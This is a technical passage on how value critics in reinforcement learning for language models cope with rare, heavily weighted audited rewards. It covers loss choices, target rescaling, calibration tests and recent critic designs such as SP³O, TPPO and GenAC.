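Gupta and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Moya and colleagues all trained without a critic, so the case for audited-only regression, and for subtracting a learned critic before weighting, rests on the algebra and on the linear regressions of Sonabend-W and colleagues. The variance formulas are exact or nearly so, but they describe an average at a single state. A neural critic has to learn that average by gradient descent from a limited number of episodes.

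## Why a critic underfits rare large targets

In the running example, only about one weighted target in 200 is 100, and the rest are 0. Squared error still has its minimum at the true state value of 0.5, but the critic's predictions can stay far from that value for a long time. This happens partly because large targets are so rare, and partly because several standard tools for stabilising training reduce their influence.

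### What a small sample contains

Suppose the critic trains on 64 episodes of one kind, such as 64 answers to the same prompt.

| Targets of 100 in the sample | Probability | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0 |
| One | 23% | 1.56 |
| Two or more | 4% | 3.13 or more |

No sample of 64 episodes has an average near 0.5. The average is right in expectation only because a quarter of the samples overestimate the value by a factor of three or more, which offsets the zeros in the rest. A critic that closely fitted each prompt's 64 episodes would predict 0 for most prompts and far too high a value for the others. A sample needs at least 139 episodes to be more likely than not to contain a target of 100.

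*Skewness* measures this asymmetry. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and about 14 for a single weighted target. Averaging $n$ targets divides it by $\sqrt n$, which leaves 1.8 for 64 episodes and 0.1 for the 19,900 episodes that bring the standard error down to 10% of the true value. In general, that level of accuracy takes

$$n = 100\left(\frac{1}{pv} - 1\right)$$

episodes, or about 10,400 at a success rate of 0.95 and 199,900 at 0.05.

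At 256 outputs per batch, 19,900 episodes would fill 78 batches even if they all used the same prompt. A real training set has many prompts, so the critic has to pool episodes from states it treats as similar. It has the problem in the table if it pools too few episodes, but pooling too many makes it give easy and hard prompts the same value.

### Step size, noise and lag

A critic doesn't compute averages directly but adjusts its predictions in small steps. The simplest model of this is a running average for a single state, which moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new target $T$:

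$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(T - V)$$

If the success rate is constant, $V$ eventually fluctuates around the right value with a variance of $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the targets. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the variance of $V$ is $49.75/199 = 0.25$, so its standard deviation is 0.5, as large as the value itself.

The estimate moves in a sawtooth pattern. A target of 100 raises it by about 1, and each zero then lowers it by 1%. Large targets arrive every 200 episodes on average, and 200 zeros remove 87% of the rise. The estimate is below 0.5 about 60% of the time, and its median is about 0.35.

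Smaller steps reduce the noise but make the estimate adjust more slowly as the policy changes. The last column of this table shows how far the estimate lags on average when the success rate rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over 3,000 such episodes.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Standard deviation at a constant success rate of 0.5 | Episodes to close 63% of a gap | Lag after the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.01 |
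| 0.001 | 0.16 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.26 |

At the smallest step size, the noise falls to 10% of its original value, but the estimate averages only 0.54 when the true value has reached 0.8. No setting in the table gives both low noise and a short lag.

When a critic predicts 0.1 where the true value is 0.5, the cause could be lag, noise or too little network capacity. If the policy stopped changing, further training would remove the lag, but the noise would remain until the trainer reduced the step size. A larger network would help only with a lack of capacity, which would leave the critic wrong even after long training on the exact values.

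A single target of 100 can also raise a neural critic's predictions for unrelated prompts, a source of error that the running average lacks.

### A good critic barely lowers the loss

Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the trainer audits every output. A critic that predicts 0.5 for every prompt has a mean squared error of 0.25, while one that predicts each prompt's true success rate has an error of 0.09. Learning to tell the two groups apart removes 64% of the error.

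With weighted targets at $p = 0.01$, the constant critic has a mean squared error of 49.75 and the perfect one 49.59, so learning the same difference now removes only 0.3% of the error. Even a critic that predicts 0 everywhere has an error of 50, within 1% of perfect. One extra target of 100 in a batch of 256 raises the batch's average error by about 39. The useful part of the gradient is the same size as before, but the random variation around it is much larger. The trainer needs about 620 episodes of each kind before the difference between their average targets is twice its standard error, compared with one or two if every output is audited.

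### What each loss function learns

Faced with occasional huge errors, an engineer might choose a loss function that is less sensitive to outliers. The *Huber loss* is a common choice. It equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows only linearly beyond it, so a single target can't produce a gradient larger than the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a prediction $V$ between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of

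$$0.995 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}V^2 + 0.005\,\big(100 - V - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

which has its minimum at $V = 0.005/0.995$, or about 0.005. The critic is then wrong by a factor of 100 however much data it gets.

Compressing the targets with a logarithm is another option. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learns many games and control tasks with a single configuration. They define

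$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x| + 1),$$

which handles negative numbers as well as positive ones. A network can predict the compressed target under squared error, and the inverse function then converts its prediction back to the original scale. In the running example, the compressed target is 4.615 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.0231, which converts back to about 0.023. The mean of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of the mean, and for targets this skewed the difference is a factor of 20.

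The same losses fail in the opposite direction on the corrected proxy reward. If the proxy accepts every answer, the target is $-99$ with probability 0.005 and 1 otherwise, and the true value is again 0.5.

| Loss | Prediction from weighted rewards | Prediction from corrected proxy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 1 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
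| Squared error on symlog targets | 0.023 | 0.948 |
| Two-hot classification, bins from −100 to 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-hot classification, bins from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.945 |

In the right-hand column, the losses that limit outliers lead the critic to predict roughly 1, the proxy's own score, because they discount the rare corrections. Those corrections contain all the information from the audits about the proxy's mistakes.

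Gradient clipping and value clipping can cause similar errors because they restrict the few large steps and leave the many small ones unchanged. Gradient clipping shrinks any batch gradient above a set size, and value clipping limits how far a prediction can usefully move from its previous value during an update.

Hafner and colleagues report that squared error on large targets can make training diverge, while absolute and Huber losses "stagnate learning". They use squared error on symlog targets for quantities such as the agent's observations. They use the classification loss in the table's last two rows for rewards and returns, which may be random.

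### Classification and its bins

A classification critic outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of values, called *bins*, and its prediction is the average of the bins weighted by these probabilities. *Two-hot encoding* turns each target into probabilities on the two nearest bins, chosen so that their weighted average equals the target. With bins ten apart, a target of 37 becomes 0.3 on the bin at 30 and 0.7 on the bin at 40. The critic then minimises the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities $q_i$ and its own, $\hat q_i$:

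$$-\sum_i q_i \log \hat q_i$$

For a single state, the best $\hat q$ is the average of the target distributions. In the running example, it puts 0.995 on the bin at 0 and 0.005 on the bin at 100, so the prediction is 0.5. If the highest bin is at 10, a target of 100 counts as 10 and the prediction falls to 0.05. The bins therefore have to cover the scaled rewards, even though every true value lies between 0 and 1. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) followed this rule in adding a two-hot critic with 255 bins to PPO, a policy gradient method. For Atari games with unclipped rewards, its bins ran from $-15{,}000$ to 15,000, which covered the largest and smallest values in training.

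The arithmetic of the running example shows some less obvious ways to go wrong:

- If the critic averages the bins on the symlog scale and converts only the result, it predicts 0.023 again. Hafner and colleagues space their bins exponentially but average them in the original units, which avoids this.
- A critic that starts with equal probabilities on evenly spaced bins from 0 to 100 initially predicts 50. Hafner and colleagues set the critic's output weights to zero at the start so that early predictions aren't too large, but this only works because their bins are symmetric around zero.
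- Some versions spread each target over several neighbouring bins. Suppose 51 bins cover exactly the range from 0 to 100, and the trainer spreads each target as a bell curve with a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin. For a target of 0, half of the curve falls outside the range. After rescaling the other half, the target's average is about 1.35, well above the value of 0.5 that the critic has to learn. Adding a few bins beyond each end of the range fixes this.

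Classification also keeps the gradient for each of the network's raw outputs between $-1$ and 1, whereas half the squared error gives a gradient of $-99.5$ for a target of 100. However, the imbalance between rare and common targets remains. The average gradient is zero at the minimum of any smooth loss, so in the running example a target of 100 has to move the prediction up 199 times as strongly as a target of 0 moves it down. With classification, the critic has to estimate a probability of 0.005, and if it estimates 0.01 its prediction doubles. Estimating this probability accurately takes as many episodes as before.

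### Evidence on classification losses

The broadest comparison is in *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024). Most of its agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and assumes the agent will choose the best one. On 60 Atari games, a *histogram loss* called HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over about six bins, clearly beat squared error. Two-hot encoding did worse than squared error, although DreamerV3 uses it successfully. The researchers suspect that two-hot targets make overfitting easier because they don't share probability with neighbouring bins. Using squared error to train a network with the same softmax output brought no gain, so the benefit came from the loss.

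One of their experiments is closer to training a policy gradient critic. They trained an actor-critic agent, which has both a policy and a critic, on 63 variants of the game Asteroids. As the network grew, performance fell significantly with squared error but improved slightly with HL-Gauss.

Their tests of why classification helps are less encouraging for audited rewards. In one, they added random noise between 0 and at most 1 to every reward in a fixed dataset, and as the noise increased, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. But this noise changes every reward a little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.29, whereas audit noise has a standard deviation of about 7 and comes almost entirely from one episode in 200. They also compared games with and without random repetition of the agent's actions. HL-Gauss was better only with the random repetition according to the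 text, but the opposite is true according to the figure's caption, so this comparison is hard to use.

The most informative test had the network estimate the value of the fixed policy that had collected the data. In this setting, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared. Farebrother and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the benefit comes from coping with targets that change during training. A critic for a policy gradient also estimates the value of one policy, but that policy keeps changing, so it could get some of the benefit. Nothing in these results suggests that a histogram loss reduces the number of audits a critic needs. (Researchers have since tried histogram losses in critics for language models, among them the HL-Gauss PPO method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, cite; the next section covers tests of such critics.)

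### Rescaling the targets

A trainer who keeps squared error can rescale the targets instead. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposes this to replace the clipping in early Atari agents, which limited all rewards to between $-1$ and 1. Clipping changes the goal, since an agent then maximises how often it gets rewards rather than their sum. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts and pellets gave the same clipped reward, although ghosts are worth far more. In the running example, clipping the weighted rewards would give the critic a value of 0.005, the frequency of audited successes.

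Their method, *PopArt*, trains the network on normalised targets,

$$\tilde T = \frac{T - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. Whenever these estimates change, PopArt also adjusts the last layer's weights and bias so that the unnormalised predictions stay exactly as they were. Without this adjustment, a single large target would change the predictions for every state.

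"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested PopArt on a regression task with rare large targets. A small network was trained to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into their numerical values, but every thousandth example had the target 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a small step size, which prevented damage from the large target but left the network learning almost nothing from the examples in between. RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, did about as badly. PopArt allowed a step size ten times larger and had much lower errors.

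The result doesn't carry over directly to audits. In that task, the rare target always came with the same distinctive input, a 1 in all 16 positions, so the network could learn to predict 65,535 for that input alone. In an audit, nothing in a model's response shows whether an auditor will check it, so the critic can't learn the large targets separately and has to average them with the zeros. Normalisation changes the targets in the running example to 14.1 and $-0.07$, which is a more convenient scale, but leaves them exactly as skewed as before.

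Slower running estimates are also safer. In the regression test, PopArt did best when each new target had a weight of about 0.3 in the estimates, so $\sigma$ jumped immediately at each large target. With audited rewards, this would shrink the steps in the layers below the last one just when an informative target arrives. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used a weight of 0.0003 per update. If each update covered one episode, the estimates would have a memory of about 3,300 episodes, which would include around 17 targets of 100 in the running example. Percentiles would be a poor alternative to the standard deviation here. Hafner and colleagues scale returns by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile when they train the policy, because this ignores outliers, but in the running example both percentiles are 0.

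Rescaling may matter less with modern optimisers. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that for agents with a single value output, Adam seemed to cancel many of the differences in scale. Like RMSprop, Adam divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its recent size, so multiplying every target by 100 has little effect on its steps. Neither optimiser makes the targets less skewed, which fits RMSprop's poor result in the regression test.

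### When a network trains mostly on zeros

Long training on zeros may also reduce the network's ability to fit new targets. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) call this decline *capacity loss* in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. They demonstrated it by training networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 30 successive sets of random targets, using the same number of steps for each set. The smaller networks fitted later targets less and less well, and the smallest deteriorated most, but networks with about a million parameters learned later targets more easily.

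*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) measured how well the last hidden layer of a game-playing agent's network distinguishes different states. It took the layer's outputs for 5,000 states and counted the independent directions in which they varied by more than a small threshold. This count, the *feature rank*, trended consistently downward only in games with sparse rewards. In extreme cases, the layer's output collapsed to nearly zero for every state, which the paper describes as overfitting to the zero function. Such a network fits a long run of zero targets very well, but it can't quickly give different states different values when a reward arrives. In a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent made progress only after its network had recovered from such a collapse.

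As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues gave the network ten extra outputs and penalised it when these moved away from a scaled copy of their initial values. This considerably improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, even for an agent with a very simple exploration strategy. The penalty slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids, but doubling the width of the affected layer reduced or removed this slowdown.

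Rare audits may or may not cause the same collapse. The targets are similar in that 99.5% of them are zero, but the true value of most states in a game like Montezuma's Revenge is close to zero for an agent that rarely finds a reward, while in the running example it is 0.5 from the start. The average gradient therefore moves the critic's predictions away from zero. Critics for language models are also far larger than these networks, and Lyle and colleagues found that larger networks with rich training signals were more robust. A milder outcome seems more likely, where the critic learns the overall average of 0.5 but few of the differences between states.

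Such flat predictions can have causes other than rare targets. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found them in critics that had a reward for every response.

### Making the rare event common

The most direct remedy is to make the large targets less rare. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that happen with a small known probability regardless of what the agent does, such as a failing link in a computer network. An audit with constant probability also fits this description. They assumed a simulator in which the trainer can make the event more frequent, and corrected for the added frequency by multiplying the affected targets by the ratio of the event's true probability to its simulated probability.

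Their method sets the event's simulated probability based on its share of the state value. If half of a state's value comes from what happens after the event, the simulator triggers the event half of the time. In one experiment, the event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary *temporal-difference learning*, which trains the predictions by bootstrapping, had larger errors than their method even with 2,300 times as many steps.

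In a second task, they estimated the value of a policy for building a telecommunications network between ten cities. At least one link failed on about 0.9% of simulated days, and their method raised that share to 15.5%. Its estimates converged quickly, while ordinary learning gave noisy estimates that converged slowly. In longer runs, the ordinary estimates reached the same value, so the rare events had slowed learning but not biased it. Rewards ranged from $-10^7$ to $10^5$, and they had to start with a step size of about 0.00003.

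In the running example, their rule would set the audit probability to 1, because unaudited episodes have a weighted reward of zero and the entire state value comes from audited ones. The advice is correct but useless, because every audit takes an expert's time, whereas triggering a link failure in a simulator takes no extra work.

A trainer can easily replay audited episodes more often. Suppose half of the critic's training examples come from audited episodes, instead of one in a hundred. To keep the average gradient the same, each audited example gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ in the loss and each unaudited one a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. For a critic that predicts 0.5, the gradient of half the squared error is then about $-2$ for an audited correct answer and about 1 for an unaudited answer, instead of $-99.5$ and 0.5. The steps are much more even, so the trainer can use a larger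 step size. But the critic now trains on the same few audited episodes 50 times as often, which makes them easier to memorise, and the replays add no information about the true success rate.

Pooling information across episodes can make better use of each audit. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that in processes with a finite number of states, a least-squares form of temporal-difference learning can estimate the values of rare events to a given relative accuracy with far less data than averaging whole episodes. Such methods combine experience from all episodes that pass through the same state. Two responses from a language model almost never share a long prefix unless the trainer arranges it, so a critic can pool them only if its network can detect when different texts are equally close to a correct answer. Even perfect pooling doesn't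 remove the randomness of the audits, because each finished response still has the same 1% chance of being audited.

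## Testing a critic, and what tests of language-model critics show

A critic trained on weighted rewards can be noisy or out of date, or fail to distinguish between states. These faults barely change its training loss, since even a perfect critic lowers that loss by less than 1%. The trainer therefore has to test the critic separately, using audits that could have gone into training.

### Calibration on held-out audits

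The easiest test to run checks whether the critic's predictions are right on average. The trainer takes audited episodes that the critic hasn't trained on, groups them by predicted value, and compares each group's average prediction with its average plain reward. If the critic predicts about 0.8 for a group, about 80% of the answers in that group should be correct. With $n$ audits in a group, the standard error of its average reward is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 audits bring it down to 0.05 or less.

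Five groups need 500 audits. At an audit probability of 0.01, collecting them would take 50,000 outputs, or 195 batches of 256, and the policy would change a lot in that time. It is better to freeze a copy of the policy and the critic, generate 500 fresh outputs and audit them all. Plain rewards are also better here, because weighted ones would need about twice as many audits for the same accuracy.

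A response counts as one observation no matter how many of its tokens fall into a group. But the trainer can reuse the same 500 audits at several positions, for example by grouping responses first by the critic's prediction at the prompt and then by its prediction halfway through the response.

In the running example, a critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere would pass this test. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the plain reward, can detect such a critic without extra audits. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant critic scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 0.167. About 22 audits are enough for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Telling apart two imperfect critics with similar scores would take many more audits.

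### Monte Carlo values

Errors of opposite sign can cancel within a group. To check a single state, the trainer saves the partial response, lets the policy complete it several times, and averages the rewards. This average is called a *Monte Carlo value*. With 25 audited continuations, its standard error is at most 0.1. The auditor should check all 25, because random audits with weighted rewards would need 4,975 continuations and about 50 audits for the same accuracy.

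Changes within a response are harder to measure. The difference between two such values has a standard error of up to 0.14, so 50 audits can establish only changes of about 0.28 or more.

If the trainer only needs the average error over many states, two continuations per state are enough. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be their rewards, $v$ the true value of the state and $V$ the critic's prediction. The two rewards are independent, so

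$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V - r_1)(V - r_2)\big] = (V - v)^2.$$

A single product is very noisy and can be negative, but the average over 100 states, which takes 200 audits, estimates the mean squared error to within about 0.02. The constant critic's error is 0.083 if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Published tests are far larger. In their study of flat critics, Li and colleagues sampled at least 128 continuations at each of 19 positions in 64 responses, more than 155,000 in all, and marked them with an automatic checker. A trainer who audits one output in a hundred would need 15.5 million training outputs to get that many audits.

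### Why explained variance misleads

Training code often reports a critic's *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the return. This measure is of little use under rare audits, because nearly all of the variation comes from the audit draw. The table shows what a perfect critic would score if success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

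| Returns | Variance | Share explained by a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewards, every output audited | 0.25 | 33% |
| Corrected proxy, 5% errors | 5.2 | 1.6% |
| Weighted rewards | 49.75 | 0.17% |

A trainer used to values like those in the first row might discard a perfect critic after seeing the last row. A single batch of 256 is too small to measure the 0.17%. In 28% of such batches, every return is zero, so the measure is undefined. In the others, it varies by roughly half a percentage point.

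A high score on weighted returns is a bad sign. Audits are unpredictable, so a critic that explains 10% of the variance on its training episodes must have memorised some of the audits. If the targets contain bootstrapped values, a high score may also mean only that the critic's predictions match its earlier ones. Computing explained variance on held-out audited episodes with their plain rewards avoids both problems, and a perfect critic would again score 33% there.

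### Value flattening

The experiments in the rest of this section gave every response a reward. They show that critics for language models struggle even then, but they don't measure how much worse the critics would do if only a few responses were audited.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, by Li and colleagues, gives the most detailed diagnosis. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The Monte Carlo values often changed sharply between neighbouring positions in a response, for example after a mistake, but the critic's predictions barely changed, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. As training went on, the critic became better at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

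They give two explanations. The first concerns the loss. With a terminal reward and no bootstrapping, every token in a response has the same target $R$. If the critic predicts $v_t$ at token $t$ and $\bar v$ on average, the mean of its squared errors over the response's tokens splits into two terms:

$$\operatorname{Mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so it penalizes any change in the critic's predictions, including correct changes.

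Even with this penalty, flat predictions aren't the best. Suppose a response has two states, a prompt with a value of 0.5 and a midpoint with a value of either 0.9 or 0.1. A critic that predicts these values exactly has an expected loss of 0.17, of which 0.04 is the variance penalty. A critic that predicts 0.5 at both states has no variance penalty, but its expected loss is 0.25, so the accurate critic will score better given enough data.

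Flat predictions do best if the critic memorises its training responses, because it can then predict 1 throughout a correct response and 0 throughout a wrong one, which makes both terms zero. Memorisation would fit the observation that the critic got better at separating responses while its predictions within each response became flatter.

Rare audits could make flattening worse. The penalty doesn't depend on $R$, so it acts the same way on every response. The first term pulls the critic towards accurate differences between states, but it contains all of the audit noise.

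The second explanation is that neighbouring states share nearly all of their text. Li and colleagues found that such states have similar representations inside the critic and produce similar gradients, and that both become less similar as the states get farther apart. Training on every token therefore repeats almost the same update many times, which pulls neighbouring predictions together.

They also reproduced flattening in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The return is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of each cell is the probability of success from there. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. But the training settings stayed the same, so the critic probably had less training data for each cell in a larger grid, which could explain part of the result.

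### Training the critic on three tokens

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only a few widely spaced tokens. It uses the tokens at 30%, 60% and 90% of each response, plus one at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy update is unchanged. The method needs no extra audits, so a trainer could combine it with audited-only regression.

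Compared with ordinary PPO, the critic's error fell by 36% at the 30% position, 11% at the 60% position and 21% at the 90% position. The error is calculated after subtracting each response's average, so it measures how well the critic predicts variation within a response, not the overall level. The critic was trained at these same positions, and Li and colleagues compared each critic with the values of its own policy, so the figures may somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

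The policies improved too. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six benchmarks of general reasoning.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | Sparse critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
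| Qwen3-8B-Base, general reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The gain over PPO is about eight points in mathematics for the smaller model but only two for the larger one.

Further runs on the smaller model cast doubt on the first explanation. Three randomly placed tokens limit the variance penalty to three predictions, as the fixed positions do, but gave 36.59% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Tokens at 20%, 50% and 80% of the response gave 44.65%. Spacing and coverage therefore seem to matter more than the number of tokens. Without the extra token at 95%, accuracy was 44.10% and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%, so the end of the response matters as well.

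### A critic that adds up log-odds

In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic correctly predicts if the value rises or falls over the course of a response. At each of five checkpoints, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts and estimated Monte Carlo values at nine positions per response, using 128 continuations from each position. They measured *sign accuracy*, which is how often the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value from one position to the next. For an ordinary PPO critic, it fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last, where guessing would give 50%. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had a single solution, and the chance of success dropped by 0.992 while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

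Even a perfect critic wouldn't reach 100% on this test. Near a value of 0.5, the difference between two Monte Carlo values has a standard error of 0.06, so these reference values often get the direction of small changes wrong. This noise explains a score somewhat below 100%, but not one below 50%.

Their alternative critic builds on Bayes' rule. If the final reward is either 0 or 1, the value of a state is the probability of success, and each new token is evidence about the outcome. The log-odds of success, $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, then change by

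$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}.$$

Suppose the value is 0.5, which means the odds of success are 1 to 1. If the next step is four times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the value to 0.8. If the model then makes a mistake that is 36 times as common in failed continuations as in successful ones, the odds fall to 1 to 9 and the value to 0.1.

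An ordinary critic predicts the value of each state separately. The TPPO critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per position and adds them up:

$$V_\phi(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first number sets the log-odds at the prompt, and each later number changes them. The critic trains only on the final outcome, with a cross-entropy loss on the value at every token. Each number affects all later predictions, so its gradient sums the errors over the rest of the response. The learned changes are not guaranteed to match the true ratios in Bayes' rule.

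This critic needs plain rewards of 0 and 1, because a weighted reward of 100 isn't a probability. The expected cross-entropy is still minimized at the true value, since the formula is linear in the target. But in a small sample with a target of 100, the average target can exceed 1, and the loss then falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. Audited-only regression avoids this, and if audit probabilities differ, each example's loss can be weighted by $1/p$. Corrected proxy rewards cause a similar problem, since they can be as low as $-99$.

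### Small gains in accuracy, large gains on benchmarks

To isolate the effect of the new critic, Wang and colleagues froze a policy based on Qwen3-8B-Base and trained three critics on it. The second column of results leaves out changes smaller than one standard error.

| Critic | Sign accuracy | Sign accuracy, larger changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
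| Cumulative log-odds, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The improvement over the ordinary critic with the same loss is two to three percentage points, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly in both columns. Yet in full training runs, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 7.0 points higher than with PPO for the 4B model (41.6% against 34.6%) and 8.4 points higher for the 8B model (45.9% against 37.5%). The critic is still wrong about nearly half of all changes, so it seems unlikely that these gains come from giving better credit to individual steps.

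This is partly because the gap between the critics widens when the policy trains too. At the last four checkpoints, the log-odds critic's sign accuracy was 3.9 to 6.8 points higher than the PPO critic's, which had got worse over time. A small advantage could also grow, because a better critic leads to a better policy, which produces different responses for the critic to learn from.

The loss also matters. The log-odds critic deteriorated early in training when it used squared error. An ordinary critic trained a better policy with cross-entropy than with squared error, although its sign accuracy on the frozen policy was almost the same with either loss. So at least some of the benchmark gain must come from something sign accuracy doesn't measure, possibly the level of the predictions. On test problems, the log-odds critic had a lower average error than the PPO critic at every position measured.

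A third result is probably weaker evidence for better credit assignment than it looks. Wang and colleagues computed each advantage twice, as the reward minus the critic's prediction and as the reward minus the Monte Carlo value, and checked whether the signs agreed. At the last four checkpoints, agreement was 15.3 to 19.9 points higher with the log-odds critic. But when rewards are 0 or 1, subtracting any number strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage for a reward of 1 and a negative advantage for a reward of 0. The log-odds critic always predicts such a number, so the signs disagree only when the Monte Carlo value equals the reward, which makes the Monte Carlo advantage zero.

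The measure therefore depends mainly on how many states still have an uncertain outcome. At the last checkpoint, the Monte Carlo value changed between positions in 67.6% of intervals for the policy trained with the log-odds critic and in 48.6% for the PPO policy. This 19.0-point difference almost equals the 19.4-point gain in agreement, and the two are within two points of each other at every checkpoint.

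The benchmark gains, including those of 6.2 and 7.4 points over GRPO, are good evidence that the method as a whole works, but much weaker evidence that it works by tracking changes in value.

### One prediction per prompt

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid predictions within a response. They plotted the values that an ordinary critic gave to correct and incorrect answers and found that the two separated only near the end. They conclude that the critic responds to cues in the final tokens instead of judging the reasoning. However, they show no Monte Carlo values for these responses. If the outcome was undecided until late, a good critic's values would also separate late.

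The SPPO critic predicts a single probability of success for each prompt, and every token in the response gets the same advantage, the reward minus that probability. With a 7B policy, SPPO averaged 58.11% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.44% for PPO and 57.44% for GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Using a smaller critic, with 1.5 billion parameters, raised SPPO's average slightly, to 58.56%. Switching an ordinary PPO critic to cross-entropy didn't help in this study, in contrast to the TPPO result.

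Wang and colleagues tested the prompt-level critic on 200 prompts with 64 responses each. Its predictions correlated with the actual success rates at 0.64, but they covered too narrow a range. The critic predicted around 0.5 for prompts that the policy almost never solved and around 0.8 for prompts that it almost always solved.

Such errors are fairly harmless when every response has a reward, but they would be harmful under rare audits if the trainer subtracted the baseline before weighting. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, a baseline of 0.5 would then raise the second moment of the policy gradient's multiplier from 5 to 25. A calibration test with 100 audits in the lowest group would easily detect this error.

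### A critic that reasons before it predicts

Another possible cause of poor critics is that predicting a value takes more computation than a single pass through a network allows. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue this from complexity theory and test it by training ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a frozen policy. They trained each size ten times, continuing each run until performance was stable. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied a lot between runs. Every response had a reward, so missing labels didn't cause these errors, and more audits alone might not fix them.

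GenAC uses a language model as the critic. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is converted to a value $V$ between 0 and 1. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic is then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (r - V)^2$, where $r$ is the policy's reward. Like the log-odds critic, it needs plain rewards in practice, because with $r = 100$ this formula gives about $-9{,}900$.

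The generative critic's mean squared error was 0.053 on problems like those in training, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. The improvement was larger on less familiar problems, such as a set of science questions, where the generative critic's error was 0.030 and the ordinary critic's was 0.058. Shan and colleagues also had both critics choose the best of several possible next steps.

| Number of candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
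|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

General ability did not make up for a lack of training on outcomes. Shan and colleagues gave GPT-5, a much stronger model, the same prompt as the trained 8B critic, and its error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic. Even a strong critic has to learn how often the policy it is judging succeeds, and under random audits it can learn that only from audited episodes or a proxy.

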